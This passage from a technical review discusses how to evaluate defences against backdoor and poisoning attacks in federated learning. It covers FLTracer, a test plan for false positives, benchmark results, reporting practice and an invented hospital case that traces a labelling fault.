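*FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system, tries to trace attacks while allowing for honest clients with unusual data. To find backdoors, it first compares the clients' image filters within a round. It then predicts each client's state from its past with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity. In general, it counts a client that differs from the others as an attacker only if the client's state also departs from the predicted one.

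In a backdoor test on small photos (CIFAR-10) in which each client held only one class, FLTracer caught 94% of attackers and flagged 7.7% of honest clients. When classes were moderately skewed across clients, it caught every attacker and flagged either 0.2% or 2.3% of honest clients. The paper gives different figures in different places, apparently because it swapped FLTracer's results with a rival method's.

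The attackers in these tests behaved honestly for 200 rounds, which gave the server a clean history. If an attack starts in round 1, FLTracer treats the clients that differ from the others as attackers without consulting their history, which would otherwise protect honest clients with unusual data. Zhang and colleagues also accept losing honest clients whose data change abruptly.

### A test plan

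A detector that is supposed to separate attacks from learning needs tests in which honest clients give it reasons for false alarms.

| Test | Set-up | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| No attackers | Train from start to finish with honest clients only | Almost no flags at any stage |
| Skewed data | Give some clients few classes or another scanner, and don't boost the attackers' updates | Skewed-data clients stay in and attackers don't |
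| Late joiners | Add honest and malicious clients halfway through | A missing history doesn't count for or against a client |
| Concept drift | Change the true rule for every client, for a third of them, and for one | The server asks about the change before excluding anyone |
| Honest label errors | Give an honest client and an attacker the same wrong labels | Both get about the same score |
| Slow and intermittent attacks | Increase the poisoned share gradually, or poison in random rounds | The server acts before the attack succeeds |
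| No explanations | Keep the inputs, clustering and threshold, but compare predictions | The attribution detector does better |

Runs without attackers can show how many honest clients a detector excludes. In such runs on CIFAR-10, Dou and colleagues found that FLAME, which clusters updates by direction, kept 57% of clients. FLDetector, which compares each update with a prediction from earlier rounds, kept 65%. The global model reached 72% accuracy with FLAME and 84% with a version of SafeFL that kept every client.

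Another version of SafeFL shows why researchers should publish raw counts. It flags every client whose loss is above the median, which should be about half the clients in any round. But the paper reports that this version kept 94% of honest clients in the same test, so either the rule or the figure must be different from what the paper describes.

Small tests can't establish a low false-positive rate. If a detector flags none of 20 honest clients, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 1% requires testing about 300 different honest clients, again with none flagged. The clients can be spread over several runs.

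The test with honest label errors also checks the experiment itself, because a detector that flags only the attacker must be responding to something other than the labels, such as boosting.

For concept drift, it matters which clients change. In one FLTracer test, every client's street photos changed from day to dusk to night in the same rounds, and the detector still blocked a backdoor. A change shared by all clients is the easiest kind to handle for a method that compares clients, so the plan also includes changes at a third of the clients and at a single client.

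### How the setting changes the result

*SoK*, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues (not the FLTracer group), tests 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, with two training rules and either similar or skewed client data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table gives the global model's average accuracy on the digits under attacks that alter the submitted models. Clients took either one training step per round or several.

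| Defence | One step, similar clients | One step, skewed clients | Several steps, similar clients | Several steps, skewed clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% | 75.1% | 56.5% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 85.9% | 59.7% |
| FoolsGold | 85.1% | 81.1% | 73.4% | 41.5% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 85.9% | 70.9% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 93.3% | 90.8% |

When clients' data was skewed, FoolsGold ranked second of the 17 defences if clients took one step, but did worse than plain averaging if they took several. Testing it in only one of these settings would have been misleading. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defences are robust on skewed data.

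FLTrust did best overall in this table. It trains a model on a small clean dataset at the server and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. It uses no explanations, so it is a natural baseline for an attribution detector whose server holds clean labelled data. But it isn't reliable on every dataset. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, the same kind of backdoor attack succeeded against FLTrust on 0.6% of digit images and 64.2% of small photos. The attack succeeded against the median on 1.0% of digit images and 93.0% of photos, compared with 68.2% of photos under plain averaging.

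None of the 17 defences uses attributions. The benchmark's code is public, so researchers could add SHERPA or RAB²-DEF and run them in the same settings. They would also have to count the honest clients each defence removes, because the published results give accuracy and attack success but not that number.

### What to report

Researchers should report false positives separately for each stage of training. If a detector flags 30% of honest clients in the first 50 rounds and none in the next 1,450, its average false positive rate is only 1%, even though it disrupted training when the model was learning fastest.

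Detection delay is the number of rounds between the first poisoned update and the server's first action against that client. The result should also include missed attacks, because the average delay over detected attacks can fall when the detector misses the ones that take longest to detect. In the FLTracer experiments, backdoors took an average of 36 rounds to reach 90% success and could then last for more than 200. An alarm after 50 rounds may therefore identify the attacker but come too late to protect the model.

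For each honest client that the server excluded, the report should give the number of rounds it missed and its accuracy on its own data with and without the global model. It should also compare the global model's accuracy on that client's kind of data with and without the client's updates.

### A worked case

In this invented case, twelve hospitals with equal weights train a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The server has 40 reference images, half from scanner A and half from scanner B, and scores each hospital by how far its attributions are from the median hospital's. In round 60, the median score is 0.10 and the adjusted scale, based on the median absolute deviation, is 0.03. Hospital H scores 0.31, which is above the cut-off of 0.19, set at three scales above the median.

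The server repeats the measurement with four new sets of images, then with a method that hides parts of each image. H has the highest score every time, so the choice of inputs or method doesn't explain the alarm. In the original set, H scores 0.12 on images from scanner A and 0.50 on images from scanner B.

Until round 57, H's overall score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, which points to a recent change. The equipment register lists two other hospitals with scanner B. They score 0.14 and 0.16 on its images, so the scanner alone isn't the reason either.

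The server also has 200 labelled images from scanner B, half of them showing pneumonia. H's model misses 38 of the 100 pneumonia cases, while the models from the other two hospitals miss 9 and 11. All three wrongly find pneumonia in six to eight of the healthy patients. H's update has a normal length, which rules out strong boosting. Its model has become much more likely to classify pneumonia cases as healthy, as it would after label flipping.

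The server cuts H's weight to a quarter of the others', which lowers its share of the average from 8.3% to 2.2%, and limits the length of its updates. It also calculates that without H, the global model would miss 10 pneumonia cases instead of the 14 it misses with H at full weight. But the model's errors on 50 X-rays of children would rise from five to seven, because H treats most of the children in the federation. The operator therefore decides not to exclude H permanently for now.

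When asked what changed after round 57, H finds that its new reporting software imports "probable pneumonia" labels from scanner B as "healthy". An outside radiologist reviews 60 of H's recent "healthy" images from that scanner and finds pneumonia in 21. H corrects the labels and trains again from the current global model. H's score falls to 0.12, and its model misses 10 of the 100 pneumonia cases. After three normal rounds, the server restores H's full weight.

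The operator records a labelling fault without accusing anyone, because the attributions, errors and wrong labels would have been the same if an employee had changed the import setting on purpose. The software's access log might show who changed the setting, but not why.
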